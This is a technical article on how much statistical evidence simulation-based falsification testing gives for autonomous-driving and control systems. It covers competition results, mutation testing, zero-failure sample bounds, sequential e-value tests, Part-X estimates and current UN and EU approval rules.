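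The counts are a poor basis for ranking the tools, and Khandait and colleagues name no winner. The ATheNA team wrote its hints after reverse-engineering each model. The FlexiFal team chose its settings by trial and error, looking for the smallest ones that still ensured success, so its perfect scores come from a search tuned to failures it had already found. CRLFal used at most 100 simulations per run, while ConBO-LS split 1,500 simulations among all the requirements of a model. The ConBO-LS results date from 2025. Not every team attempted every requirement, and the teams used different computers and software versions.

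The reported average number of simulations is meant to cover only successful runs, so it can understate how many simulations a search needs per failure found. ForeSee's average on AT1 is 473, but if its two failed runs each used the full 1,500, it ran about 850 simulations for each failure it found. ConBO-LS succeeded once on CC4, yet its entry gives a mean of 1,387 and a median of 1,500. The mean and median of a single run would be equal, so that entry probably includes the failed runs.

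### How much a failed search tells

Suppose that, before the search, testers give probability $\pi$ to the system having a failure of a certain kind, and that the search would find such a failure with probability $d$. After a search that finds nothing, the probability should be

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}.$$

If testers start with a 50% probability that a failure exists, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 17% with a detection rate of 0.8, but only to 47% with a rate of 0.1. A random search for the failure in AT1 has a detection rate close to zero, so 1,500 passing simulations should barely change the testers' estimate.

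The rate $d$ has to be measured on failures of the same kind as those being searched for, and a measured rate is most easily misused when this condition is ignored. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* ran four search algorithms 30 times each, with at most 300 simulations per run, on the same fuel control system with different controllers. With the traditional controller, the four algorithms found a counterexample in 0, 0, 9 and 11 runs. With one of the neural-network controllers, they found one in 30, 10, 0 and 0 runs, in the same order. A team that chose the algorithm with the highest detection rate on the traditional controller would have picked the fourth, which found no counterexamples on this neural-network controller.

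### How many runs

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a detection rate. ForeSee found the AT1 counterexample in eight of them. The 95% lower bound on its rate is the value of $p$ at which eight or more finds would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.49.$$

Five independent runs would then all miss the failure with probability $(1-0.49)^5$, or about 3%. Using the observed rate of 0.8 would give 0.03%, about a hundred times lower than the data justify.

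| Finds in ten runs | 95% lower bound on the detection rate | Chance that five runs all miss, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0.61 | 1% |
| 8 | 0.49 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 28% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

ForeSee falsified AT1 in five of ten runs in 2025 and eight of ten in 2026. The tool may have improved, but if its success rate were 0.65 in both years, the two counts would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Even a search that finds a failure in every run needs 29 runs to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 0.9.

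The calculation for five runs assumes that the runs are independent. Repeating a grid or an unscrambled Halton sequence gives the same result again. Ten runs of a language model that proposes full throttle every time are also closer to one observation than to ten.

A success rate averaged over many failures can greatly overstate the chance of finding a particular one. In the fixed format, random search was run on 16 requirements for the transmission and the line of cars. It succeeded in all ten runs on 13 of them, in six runs on one, and in none on AT1 and CC4. That is 136 finds in 160 runs, or 85%. If every failure had an 85% chance of being found in each run, five runs would miss a given failure less than once in 10,000 times. But five more runs would almost certainly miss AT1 and CC4 again, and those are one-eighth of the requirements. Repeating a search does very little to find failures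 that it misses consistently rather than by chance.

Measuring the miss rate requires many different failures as well as repeated runs, and the results for each failure should be reported separately. If the budget is tight, it seems better to use 30 failures with a few runs each than three failures with 30 runs each.

### Where known failures come from

We can't calculate a search's detection rate from the failures it finds on an ordinary system, because nobody knows how many it missed. *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports that its generator found on average 77% more failures than the best alternative on Apollo and 99% more on Autoware, both open-source driving systems. This comparison is useful for choosing a generator, but even the best generator may still miss most of the failures.

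One source of known failures is mutation testing, in which engineers put small faults into a system and count how many the tests detect. Kavak, Kilincceker and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models*, did this at a company that makes ventilation systems. They created 459 altered versions of three production models, and the company's existing tests caught 250 of them. The tests for one model reached 100% decision and condition coverage but missed 16 of 89 faults. On another model, the best single test caught 40.1% of the faults and all 21 tests together caught 41.0%, so the other 20 tests caught almost none of the faults that the best one missed.

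Some of the 209 alterations that the tests missed may not be real faults, because some alterations make no difference to what the system does. For example, changing the way a block multiplies signals has no effect if the multiplier is a single number. Kavak and colleagues had to look for these "equivalent mutants" by hand. An altered system should count as a test of a falsification search only if simulation has confirmed at least one counterexample for it at a point where the original system passes.

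Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposes putting the faults into the messages passed between the parts of a driving system. A test program could remove a detected pedestrian from the perception output between the second and third seconds of a run, add an object that isn't there, or shift an object's position. Shin derives the faults from a hazard analysis so that they represent plausible dangers. The paper is a research plan with no experiments yet, but the idea suits perception well because testers can create failures without retraining a neural network.

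In the invented example, the test program could delete the pedestrian from the messages whenever sun elevation, rain and contrast fall within three chosen bands. The testers would then know the exact location and volume of the failing region. They would still have to confirm that the deletion causes a collision because, as Shin notes, a car that relies mainly on lidar may brake anyway.

Older versions of the software are another source of known failures. If a team has fixed a failure, it can run its current search on the version that still had the failure and see whether the search finds it. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) turns a single driving failure into a family of scenarios, for example by changing the weather or the positions of other road users while keeping the conflict that caused the collision. The scenarios are meant for checking later software versions, but they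 could also show how much of the parameter space the old failure occupied.

Artificial benchmarks avoid the need for a faulty product. FalBenchGen generates them by training neural networks on input and output signals chosen to satisfy a given formula. Five of its models, SB1 to SB5, have been in ARCH-COMP since 2025. On SB3 in 2026, ARIsTEO succeeded once, ForeSee five times, ATheNA eight times and FlexiFal ten times. ARIsTEO's one success took only eight simulations, so that run alone would have made the tool look effective. No tool falsified SB2 in 2025 or 2026. Without a known counterexample, SB2 can't contribute to a detection rate, since finding nothing may be the correct result.

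### Are planted failures too easy?

Planted failures may be easier to find than real ones, because people plant faults they can imagine and a crude alteration often breaks the system over a large part of the space. Mutation testing relies on the "coupling effect", the hypothesis that tests which catch simple faults also catch complicated ones. Shin writes that researchers have confirmed it for conventional software but still need to check it for driving systems, where many accidents arise from interactions between components. Failures from older versions are also biased if an earlier search found them, since they are already known to be findable by a search. Failures discovered on the road or on a test track are therefore more valuable.

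Part of measuring how often a search misses failures is grading them by difficulty. Kundu and colleagues define a degree of difficulty as the percentage of random simulations that violate the requirement, with a lower percentage meaning a harder problem. A team that worries about faults filling a thousandth of the space can plant faults of that size and ignore results on larger ones. However, this percentage does not fully capture how hard a failure is for a particular tool to find. AFC33 is rated extremely hard, yet one tool found a counterexample with its first simulation every time, while GLLMPro sometimes missed CC5, which is rated easy. The planted failures should therefore also vary in whether they lie at the edge or in the middle of the space, how many parameters they involve, and whether the margin falls gradually towards them.

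If the people who tune the search know the planted failures, they can adjust it until it finds them, as the FlexiFal team openly did. Someone else should plant a fresh set after the search settings are final.

Even with these precautions, planted failures give stronger evidence that a search is inadequate than that it is adequate. A search that misses easy planted failures cannot support any conclusion about hard ones, but finding all the planted ones shows only that the search finds similar failures.

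For narrow perception faults, however, testers can plant failures that are about as hard to find as failures of their size can be, with little extra simulation. Suppose a fault changes nothing outside its bands, like the deleted pedestrian in the invented example. Until a search simulates a point inside the bands, it gets the same margins as it would on the unaltered car, so it chooses the same points, provided that the random seeds are the same and the simulator is repeatable. Testers can therefore run the search once on the unaltered car, keep the log, and then place thousands of imaginary faults at random positions. For each fault, they check whether any logged point falls inside its bands and, if one does, simulate that point with the fault switched on to confirm the collision.

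If the search has collapsed onto high speeds and only 300 of its 3,000 simulations are random, it will hit about 26% of the faults that each fill a thousandth of the space. Repeating the search with ten different seeds would show how much this figure varies, and would take 30,000 simulations, or three weeks on one computer. The figure will usually be too low for faults where the margin falls gradually nearby, because a directed search can follow the slope. A real camera fault may also lower the detector's confidence nearby, which could help a search find it. Deleting messages does not reproduce this effect.

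## Bounding the failing share of the space after a search finds nothing

Planted faults show how well a search finds faults of that kind. To bound the failing share of the space, testers need a confirmatory sample and a short calculation, but they don't have to guess what kind of fault the car has.

### The zero-failure bound

If the failing share is $p$, one simulation drawn at random passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent simulations all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. When this probability is at most 0.05, a system with a failing share of $p$ or more would rarely produce an unbroken run of passes. Testers who see such a run can claim, with 95% confidence, that the share is below $p$. Solving $(1-p)^n\le 0.05$ for $n$ gives

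$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)},$$

which is roughly $3/p$ when $p$ is small.

| Limit on the failing share | Simulations, all passing | Time at one minute each | Chance that the invented car passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 5 hours | 74% |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 2 days | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 3 weeks | practically zero |

The 95% means that at most one in twenty systems exactly at the limit would pass the test. It is not the probability that this particular car is below the limit, which also depends on what the testers believed beforehand. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) takes this Bayesian approach and starts by assuming that every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $f$ failures in $n$ trials, the average estimate is then $(f+1)/(n+2)$. In a worked example, three sensor channels miss an intruder in 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 test-track runs,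 which gives estimates of about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If every trial passes, this assumption gives almost the same 95% limit as the formula above (298 passes for a limit of 1%, instead of 299).

The formula does not depend on the number of parameters. A covering proof that took 7,776 simulations in five dimensions took 60 million in ten, but 299 random simulations that all pass bound the failing share at 1% in both cases. Random sampling needs far fewer simulations because it supports a much weaker claim.

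The formula assumes that every simulation has the same chance of failing and that the results are independent. A team can break these assumptions without noticing. Suppose the simulator crashes more often in heavy rain, and a script replaces each crashed run with a new draw. The sample then contains too little heavy rain, and the bound no longer applies to the declared distribution. Counting every crashed run as a failure is conservative but keeps the bound valid.

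### Which distribution the claim is about

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability of failure per random scenario as

$$\theta=\int_D I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx,$$

where $D$ is the space of scenarios in which the car is designed to drive, $I(x)$ is 1 if the car fails in scenario $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $Op$ is the exposure distribution. Replacing $Op$ with a uniform distribution turns $\theta$ into the failing share by volume. The required number of simulations stays the same, but the claim changes.

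Suppose each of the three failing bands in the invented example covers 30% of real driving, independently of the others. The failing share is still 0.001 by volume, but it is 0.027 by exposure. If 299 scenarios are drawn uniformly, all of them would pass 74% of the time. If they are drawn from the exposure distribution, all of them would pass about once in 3,500 attempts. If each band covers only 2% of real driving, the failing share by exposure is 0.000008, and even 29,956 draws from the exposure distribution would usually all pass.

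Testers who know that the exposure density is nowhere more than $c$ times the uniform density can convert a bound on the failing share of volume into a bound on the failing share of exposure by multiplying it by $c$. With five independent parameters, each with a density up to three times uniform, $c$ is $3^5=243$, so a bound of 0.1% by volume becomes 24% by exposure. Drawing a second sample from the exposure distribution itself is far better.

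Estimating that distribution requires data on how often low sun, heavy rain and dark clothing coincide, and such data may be scarce. A uniform distribution is at least one that anyone can reproduce. Zhao and colleagues also allow testing one type of scenario at a time, if the estimate accounts for how often each type occurs and how conditions vary within it. For very small probabilities, importance sampling can reduce the number of simulations by drawing dangerous conditions more often and giving their results correspondingly smaller weights.

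### Why the search's own simulations do not count

The formula requires each simulation to have a chance of at least $p$ of landing in the failing region, wherever that region is. A directed search doesn't guarantee this, so a team that runs 3,000 directed simulations without a failure can't put $n=3{,}000$ into the formula and claim a failing share below 0.1%. In the collapsed search described earlier, almost every simulation had a high vehicle speed and a sun elevation near 0.67. If the car failed at every sun elevation below 0.5, half the space would fail, yet all 3,000 simulations could still pass.

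If a fault lowers the margin in nearby scenarios, a directed search that finds no failure may well be stronger evidence against that fault than the same number of random tests that all pass, but the invented fault does not lower the margin nearby.

An independent sample solves the problem because the search doesn't affect where its points fall. After the search, the testers freeze the software, declare the distribution and sample size, draw new random numbers, and count every result. They can also include the sample in the search itself. If a plan reserves 300 of 3,000 simulations for independent uniform draws, and all 300 pass, they support an upper limit of 1% on the failing share. The other 2,700 don't lower that limit, though they may have found failures that would have raised it if the testers hadn't fixed them.

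Finding and fixing many failures does not show that the failing share of the space is small. Zhao and colleagues describe a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of bugs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A directed search could find dozens of such bugs while missing one that causes a failure every week.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses deliberately chosen tests differently. The method assigns each passed test a probability that no hidden failure lies in its neighbourhood, and combines these probabilities into an overall confidence that the vehicle avoids collisions in a stated proportion of situations. The assumed risk falls as more neighbouring tests pass and as the situation gets easier. The method therefore relies on neighbouring tests being informative, and they are not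 when detection switches off within a narrow band. It also assigns zero risk to situations that need little or no action from the vehicle and does not sample them, so it cannot reveal an unexpected failure there.

### Retesting and extending the sample

A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test. If its makers may try five times with fresh samples and report the best result, the chance of at least one pass is

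$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%.$$

A team may fail the test, make a repair that does nothing, test again, and sincerely believe the repair worked when the new sample passes. Strictly speaking, each new version is a new system with its own 5% risk of passing wrongly. But a regulator who sees only the version that passed needs to know how many versions came before it.

One remedy is to divide the 5% risk among the attempts in advance. If five attempts are allowed, each gets a 1% risk and needs 459 passes instead of 299 to limit the failing share to 1%. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the first can use a 2.5% risk, the second 1.25%, halving each time. The first three attempts then need 368, 437 and 505 passes, and each later one needs about 69 more than the one before. The total risk stays below 5% however many attempts are made.

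Each attempt also needs a new sample. If a team fixes the one failure in a sample of 299 points and reruns the same points, the sample is no longer independent of the software, because the team changed the software to pass it.

Extending a sample after a failure also weakens the result, but less obviously. The Clopper–Pearson calculation, a standard method for samples that contain failures, supports a 1% limit after 473 simulations with one failure or 628 with two. These numbers are correct if the testers fix the sample size beforehand. If they instead plan for 299 simulations and extend to 473 after one failure, a system exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing, up from 5%. Allowing a second extension, to 628 after two failures, raises the chance to 9.3%.

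If an analyst recalculates an ordinary significance test after every observation and stops as soon as the result looks good enough, the probability of a false positive tends to one (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026, *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*). This happens because the analyst has several chances to accept. Monitoring a zero-failure test doesn't raise the probability of a false positive, because the test can stop early only with a rejection.

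*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) addresses the corresponding Bayesian question of how many further passes an assessor needs after one failure to return to 95% confidence. The number depends on the assessor's starting beliefs. Under one of the four sets of beliefs studied, confidence drops to zero after a single failure.

### Sequential tests and e-values

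Testers who want to look at the results as they arrive can use a test based on e-values, which allows this. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of a bettor who wagers against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence that the hypothesis is false.

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, give a small example. The hypothesis is that a robot ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted at least 10% of the time. The bettor starts with 1 unit, which grows by a factor of 1.05 after each good outcome and shrinks by a factor of 0.55 after each bad one. If bad outcomes occur exactly 10% of the time, the average factor is

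$$0.9\times 1.05+0.1\times 0.55=1,$$

so the bettor can't expect to gain. If they are more frequent, the bettor loses on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality adds that in such a game the chance of *ever* reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long it continues. The testers can therefore check after every run, stop when the winnings reach 20, and reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence. Sixty-two good outcomes in a row are enough.

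For a general limit $p$, the factor is $1+\lambda(p-Z)$, where $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The testers choose $\lambda$, the size of the bet, before the simulation. These are the total numbers of simulations needed to show that the failing share is below 1%:

| Test | No failure | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size and allowed failures fixed in advance | 299 | 473 | 628 |
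| Bet with $\lambda=0.9$ | 335 | 583 | 832 |
| Bet with $\lambda=0.5$ | 601 | 739 | 877 |

The largest permitted bet is $\lambda=1/(1-p)$. With this bet, a pass multiplies the winnings by $1/(1-p)$ and a failure reduces them to zero, so the bettor reaches 20 after $n$ passes without a failure when $(1-p)^n\le 0.05$, the same condition as in the zero-failure test. With smaller bets, the bettor needs more tests to reach 20 if all of them pass, but keeps some winnings after a failure.

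Smaller bets are useful for systems that are good enough but not perfect. The invented car has a failing share of 0.001, well below 1%, yet the zero-failure test with 299 simulations would fail to certify it 26% of the time. With $\lambda=0.5$, the sequential test would eventually certify it, after about 700 simulations on average.

Unlike ordinary significance levels, independent e-values for the same hypothesis can also be multiplied. In Farzaneh and Simeone's example, two laboratories obtain 7.3 and 8.7, which are both below the threshold of 20, but their product is about 63.5. Two teams testing the same software version could combine their samples this way, as long as nobody leaves out a third team because of its result.

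E-values let a search stop at any time, but they don't correct for where it samples. They are valid only if every new simulation has at least the hypothesised chance of failing, given all the earlier results. If a directed search avoids the failing region, the e-value can easily grow large even when the hypothesis is true.

### How Part-X estimates the failing volume

Part-X tries to get a statement about the failing share from the directed search itself. The algorithm of Pedrielli and colleagues works as follows:

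1. Treat the whole space as one undecided region.
2. In each undecided region, run a minimum number of simulations spread out as a Latin hypercube, reusing earlier ones. Add more by Bayesian optimization.
3. Fit a separate surrogate, a Gaussian process, to the margins in each region.
4. Use the surrogate to estimate the lowest and highest plausible margins in the region. This takes no further simulations.
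5. If the lowest plausible margin is positive, label the region as satisfying the requirement. If the highest is negative, label it as violating. Otherwise, cut the region into equal parts along a randomly chosen parameter and return to step 2, unless it has reached the minimum size.
6. Spend some simulations on regions that already have a label, with more going to those where the surrogate considers failure more likely. Withdraw the label if the updated surrogate no longer supports it.

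The process ends when the budget runs out or no undecided region remains. The estimated failing volume is either the total volume of the violating regions or the share of the space where a chosen quantile of the surrogate's prediction is negative. A cautious user can add the volume of the undecided regions to the first estimate.

Pedrielli and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the volume with wrong labels stays below a tolerated amount. They assume that:

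- the space is closed and bounded;
- the space divides into pieces of positive volume, within each of which the margin is smooth;
- the settings of the Gaussian process, including its length scales, are known;
- the model fitted to the initial sample passes cross-validation, a check in which it predicts points left out of the fit;
- the margin is bounded.

Part-X improves on a single smooth surrogate by allowing the margin to jump between pieces, but it still has to find the piece that fails. In the invented example, 40 simulations across the whole space would miss the failing region about 96% of the time. Part-X could then label the entire space as satisfying, and cross-validation on those 40 points would not reveal the error.

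The theorem's numbers are also weak for small samples. For each region with $n$ simulations, the guaranteed probability contains a factor of at most

$$1-\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)+2\ln n+1}{n},$$

where $\alpha$ is a chosen error level. With $n=40$ and $\alpha=0.05$ this is 0.72, and the factors multiply, so ten such regions bring the guarantee down to 4% or less. The result from learning theory behind this factor also concerns random samples, whereas Part-X picks many of its points by Bayesian optimization.

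In practice the estimates can be much better than the theorem guarantees, at least for a smooth margin in three dimensions. Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground, varying three starting angles, with 50 runs of 5,000 simulations each. From a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated a failing volume of 0.000687, and 250,000 random simulations gave 0.000679. At 2,338 feet, failures were far rarer, and Part-X found a failure in 35 of 50 runs, compared with 15 for random sampling. At 2,338.5 feet neither method found a failure, but Part-X still reported an upper bound of about nine in a million.

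The confidence bounds in this experiment describe how much the estimate varied across the 50 runs. If every run has the same error, the estimates are close together and the interval is narrow around a wrong value.

### Part-X in the 2026 competition

Part-X was the only tool in ARCH-COMP 2026 to report bounds on the failing volume. Khandait and colleagues give these bounds without an in-depth analysis, but they can be checked against the random search results in the same report. In the table below, the last column divides the number of failures random search found by the number of simulations it ran, assuming each unsuccessful run used its full 1,500. Where random search found no failures, the column gives the zero-failure bound for 15,000 passing simulations. All the results are for the fixed input format.

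| Requirement | Part-X runs that found a failure | Part-X's 95% upper bound | Random runs that found a failure | Failing share according to random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 10 of 10 | 0.000558 | 0 of 10 | below 0.0002 |
| AT52 (time in second gear) | 10 of 10 | 0 | 10 of 10 | about 0.013 |
| CC4 (gap between cars) | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 of 10 | below 0.0002 |
| CCx (all gaps between cars) | 10 of 10 | 0 | 6 of 10 | about 0.0007 |

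On CC4, Part-X found no counterexamples and reported an upper bound of zero on the failing share of the space, although CRLFal and ForeSee each found counterexamples in eight of ten runs. The failing share is evidently tiny, so zero may be close to the true volume, but it does not prove that the system is safe.

The bound for CCx is harder to justify. Part-X reported a bound of zero even though it found counterexamples in all ten runs. With freely chosen input formats, it found them in nine runs and again reported zero. The zero bound for AT52 is even harder to justify, because about one random simulation in 74 violates that requirement. Rounding does not explain these zeros, because the same table gives a bound of 0.000027 for the steam condenser.

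The number of dimensions probably explains the estimates of zero for CC4 and CCx. In both, throttle and brake each take 20 values over time, so the space has 40 dimensions. Halving every parameter once would create about a trillion regions, but a budget of 2,000 simulations with at least 20 per region allows at most 100 regions. A failing point in such a large region lowers the surrogate's prediction only near that point, in a tiny fraction of the region's volume. If Khandait and colleagues computed the bounds from the variation between runs, as in the F-16 experiment, ten runs that each estimated zero would give an interval from zero to zero.

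Part-X did well as a search, falsifying AT1 in every run after about 30 simulations on average. The 15,000 random tests on CC4, all of which passed, are better evidence for a bound on the failing share. They support an upper limit of 0.02% without a surrogate, and that limit is consistent with the counterexamples other tools found.

### What a near-zero share leaves open

A correct bound close to zero still allows failures. A limit of 0.0001 rules out a failing region that fills a thousandth of the space, such as the one in the invented example, but it allows a region a tenth of the permitted size, or a thousand tiny regions that add up to less than the limit. A later directed search could find one of these on its first attempt without contradicting the bound.

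A small failing share can also be unacceptable when the cars face the scenario often. If a fleet meets pedestrians ten million times a year and the failing share by exposure is 0.0001, the cars will fail about a thousand times a year. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is below one in ten million takes about 30 million simulations without a failure. At a minute each, these would take 57 years on one computer or three weeks on a thousand. At such low probabilities, differences between the simulator and the road are likely to matter more than the sampling error.

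The bound also doesn't show where the remaining failures are. If they all occur at dusk in the rain, a driver who commutes at that hour faces a much higher risk than average. Testers concerned about such a condition need a separate confirmatory sample within it. Another 299 scenarios drawn from dusk and rain, all passing, would bound the failing share there at 1%.

### Combining evidence about components

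Testers can get a tighter upper bound on the failing share from the same number of simulations if they can prove that part of the space is safe. *ScenicProver* supports this for systems built from separate components. The user writes a contract for each component, stating what the component guarantees and under which assumptions. The user can support a contract with a proof checked by the program Lean, a set of random simulations, or an outside assumption such as a manufacturer's specification.

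In the main example, a car must brake automatically to keep its distance from the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and takes the median of the three readings. The radar's specification holds if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's holds if there is no rain or snow. When both hold, the radar and laser readings are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong. Both conditions hold in 35% of the scenarios, which need no simulation, so the whole testing budget goes to the other 65%.

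The saving follows from the zero-failure formula. If 299 random simulations from the untested 65% of the space all pass, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of that part fails, which is at most 0.65% of the whole space.

To combine contracts that must all hold, *ScenicProver* adds up their possible failures. If one contract holds with probability at least $p_1$ and another with at least $p_2$, both hold with probability at least

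$$p_1+p_2-1.$$

This is valid even if the two failures tend to occur together. In the example, the study assumes that the brakes slow the car by a stated amount in at least 99% of cases, so the bound for the whole system cannot exceed 99%, however many simulations pass.

After eight hours of testing, the combined evidence showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system at once for the same time gave a bound of 91.55% at the same confidence, which the combined method exceeded after 15 minutes. For a drone flying along a wall, where proofs and specifications covered 53% of the scenarios, the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. The upper bound on the failure probability therefore fell from 0.39% to 0.19%, about what one would expect from having to test only 47% of the space.

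The tool fixes the number of simulations in advance, or derives it from a time budget, and so avoids optional stopping. It also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent and multiplies their confidence levels, so two at 99.9% give 99.8%. Without this assumption, adding the two error probabilities of 0.1% gives practically the same result.

A false specification would be a more serious problem. If the radar sometimes misses a wide car, failures could occur in the 35% of the space that nobody simulated. The study also models the camera's output as the true distance plus a little random noise, so the bounds apply to a simulated car without a perception network. For a camera-based system, the method would work best where other sensors can override the camera. The remaining conditions would still need a confirmatory sample with the real network in the loop.

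## What regulations, standards and developers ask for today

The main rules for approving driverless vehicles do not set a number of simulations that an outside assessor could check, such as a confirmatory sample of 299 or 2,995. They mostly require the manufacturer to choose and defend its own scenarios, measures and targets. The manufacturer therefore proposes the size of a search, and an authority accepts or rejects it.

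### The new UN regulation

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the resulting texts, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice dated 30 July 2026, it will count as adopted after six months, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

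The regulation relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the drafts depend more on this argument, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The session report is in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft of the companion global regulation has no single performance metric.

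*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, a company that sells test software for automated vehicles, quotes or paraphrases the regulation's clauses on coverage. These clauses refer to the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive.

| Clause | Requirement | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3.2.14 | The manufacturer describes how it selects scenarios and explores the parameter space | The search method and the number of simulations |
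| 7.3.2.16(a) | The manufacturer explains its method, metrics and targets for "reasonable" coverage of the domain | The metric and the target |
| 8.3.1.4(g) | The evidence reasonably covers foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the domain's boundaries | What counts as reasonable |
| 8.3.2.1.2 | The assessor checks that virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case | How to combine the three |

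None of these clauses sets a search budget or a stopping rule. A falsification search would be a natural way to meet 7.3.2.14, but even a weak coverage measure might satisfy 7.3.2.16(a). A manufacturer could choose single-parameter bins as its metric and 100% as its target, and the assessor would decide whether that passes. Reaching that target takes only ten simulations in the invented example.

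Foretellix also claims that distance driven does not count as evidence under the regulation. The clauses it quotes don't support this, and clause 8.3.2.1.2 lists real-world tests as one of three sources of evidence.

### Guidance still in draft

A separate guidance document will help authorities interpret these clauses. The UN working group on automated vehicles sent it to the forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

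An April 2026 proposal from the European Commission on clause 7.3.2.14 encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number. It also removes earlier references to statistical methods for assessing sample size, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A manufacturer could still use the zero-failure formula to justify its number of scenarios, but under this wording an assessor could not cite the guidance when asking for the formula.

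According to the same summary, the diversity of scenarios depends on the vehicle's intended use and operating conditions. This is a good reason not to prescribe one list of scenarios for every vehicle, but a weaker reason to drop sample-size methods, because the zero-failure formula gives the same sample size however varied the scenarios are.

A companion proposal on clause 8.3.2.1.2 lists four things to consider when judging coverage: the operating environment, the driving skills shown, scenario types, and compliance with traffic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a footnote states that none of them is enough by itself.

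According to GlobalAutoRegs, another proposal would let assessors request evidence on scenarios the manufacturer left out and vary the starting conditions and parameter ranges of those it included. A further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), explains how to choose scenarios for "confirmatory testing", which may take place in simulation. When choosing them, the assessor may consider the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case.

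Confirmatory testing in this sense differs from a confirmatory sample. An assessor who picks ten scenarios by judgment can expose a false claim, but if all ten pass, the results put no bound on the share of scenarios that would fail.

The drafters consider the testing provisions unfinished. Papers from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), include the suitability of the tests supporting a safety case among the items that need further work. In one of these papers, the United Kingdom points out that some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa.

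### Fixed scenarios in the EU rules

The European Union has binding rules for some driverless vehicles, such as shuttles in a predefined area. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) goes further than the UN clauses by setting values for some scenarios. Point 1.4.3.1.1 of Annex III, Part 1, requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid colliding with an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian from view, point 1.4.3.1.3 requires only that the vehicle reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

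For road users who cut into the vehicle's lane, point 1.4.2 sets a limit based on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed $v$. The vehicle must avoid the collision if this time is longer than

$$\frac{v}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $\beta$ is the assumed maximum deceleration, $\rho$ the delay before braking starts and $\tau$ the time that the brakes take to reach full force. With the values for an ordinary vehicle (6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds) and a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. The requirement applies whatever the environmental conditions, provided that the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

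These are absence claims. The pedestrian rule covers every combination of speeds within its limits, so a car that fails at even one combination violates it. If the invented car's operating conditions include the three failing bands, the car violates the rule even though it passes in 99.9% of the space. Part 1 does not specify how many combinations to test, so a manufacturer could present a handful of passes as evidence for a claim about infinitely many combinations.

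The manufacturer also sets the boundaries of the operational design domain (Annex II, point 3.1.4). It could exclude heavy rain, which would remove the invented fault from the test space, provided that the car recognises heavy rain and stops safely in it. The manufacturer would then need a separate search to test that recognition.

For scenarios not on the list, the regulation's definition of critical scenarios mentions heavy rain and low sunlight that dazzles cameras, which are the kind of condition that causes the invented fault. Appendix 1 to Part 1 requires evidence for the parameter assumptions and states that the values for critical scenarios should not be limited to those already observed in databases. A range taken only from recorded traffic would therefore be hard to defend, but the appendix does not specify how densely to sample a wider one.

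### One fatality in ten million hours

Annex II, point 7.1.1 leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer, but the European Commission suggests an indicative overall risk value in a footnote: $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation for market introduction. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

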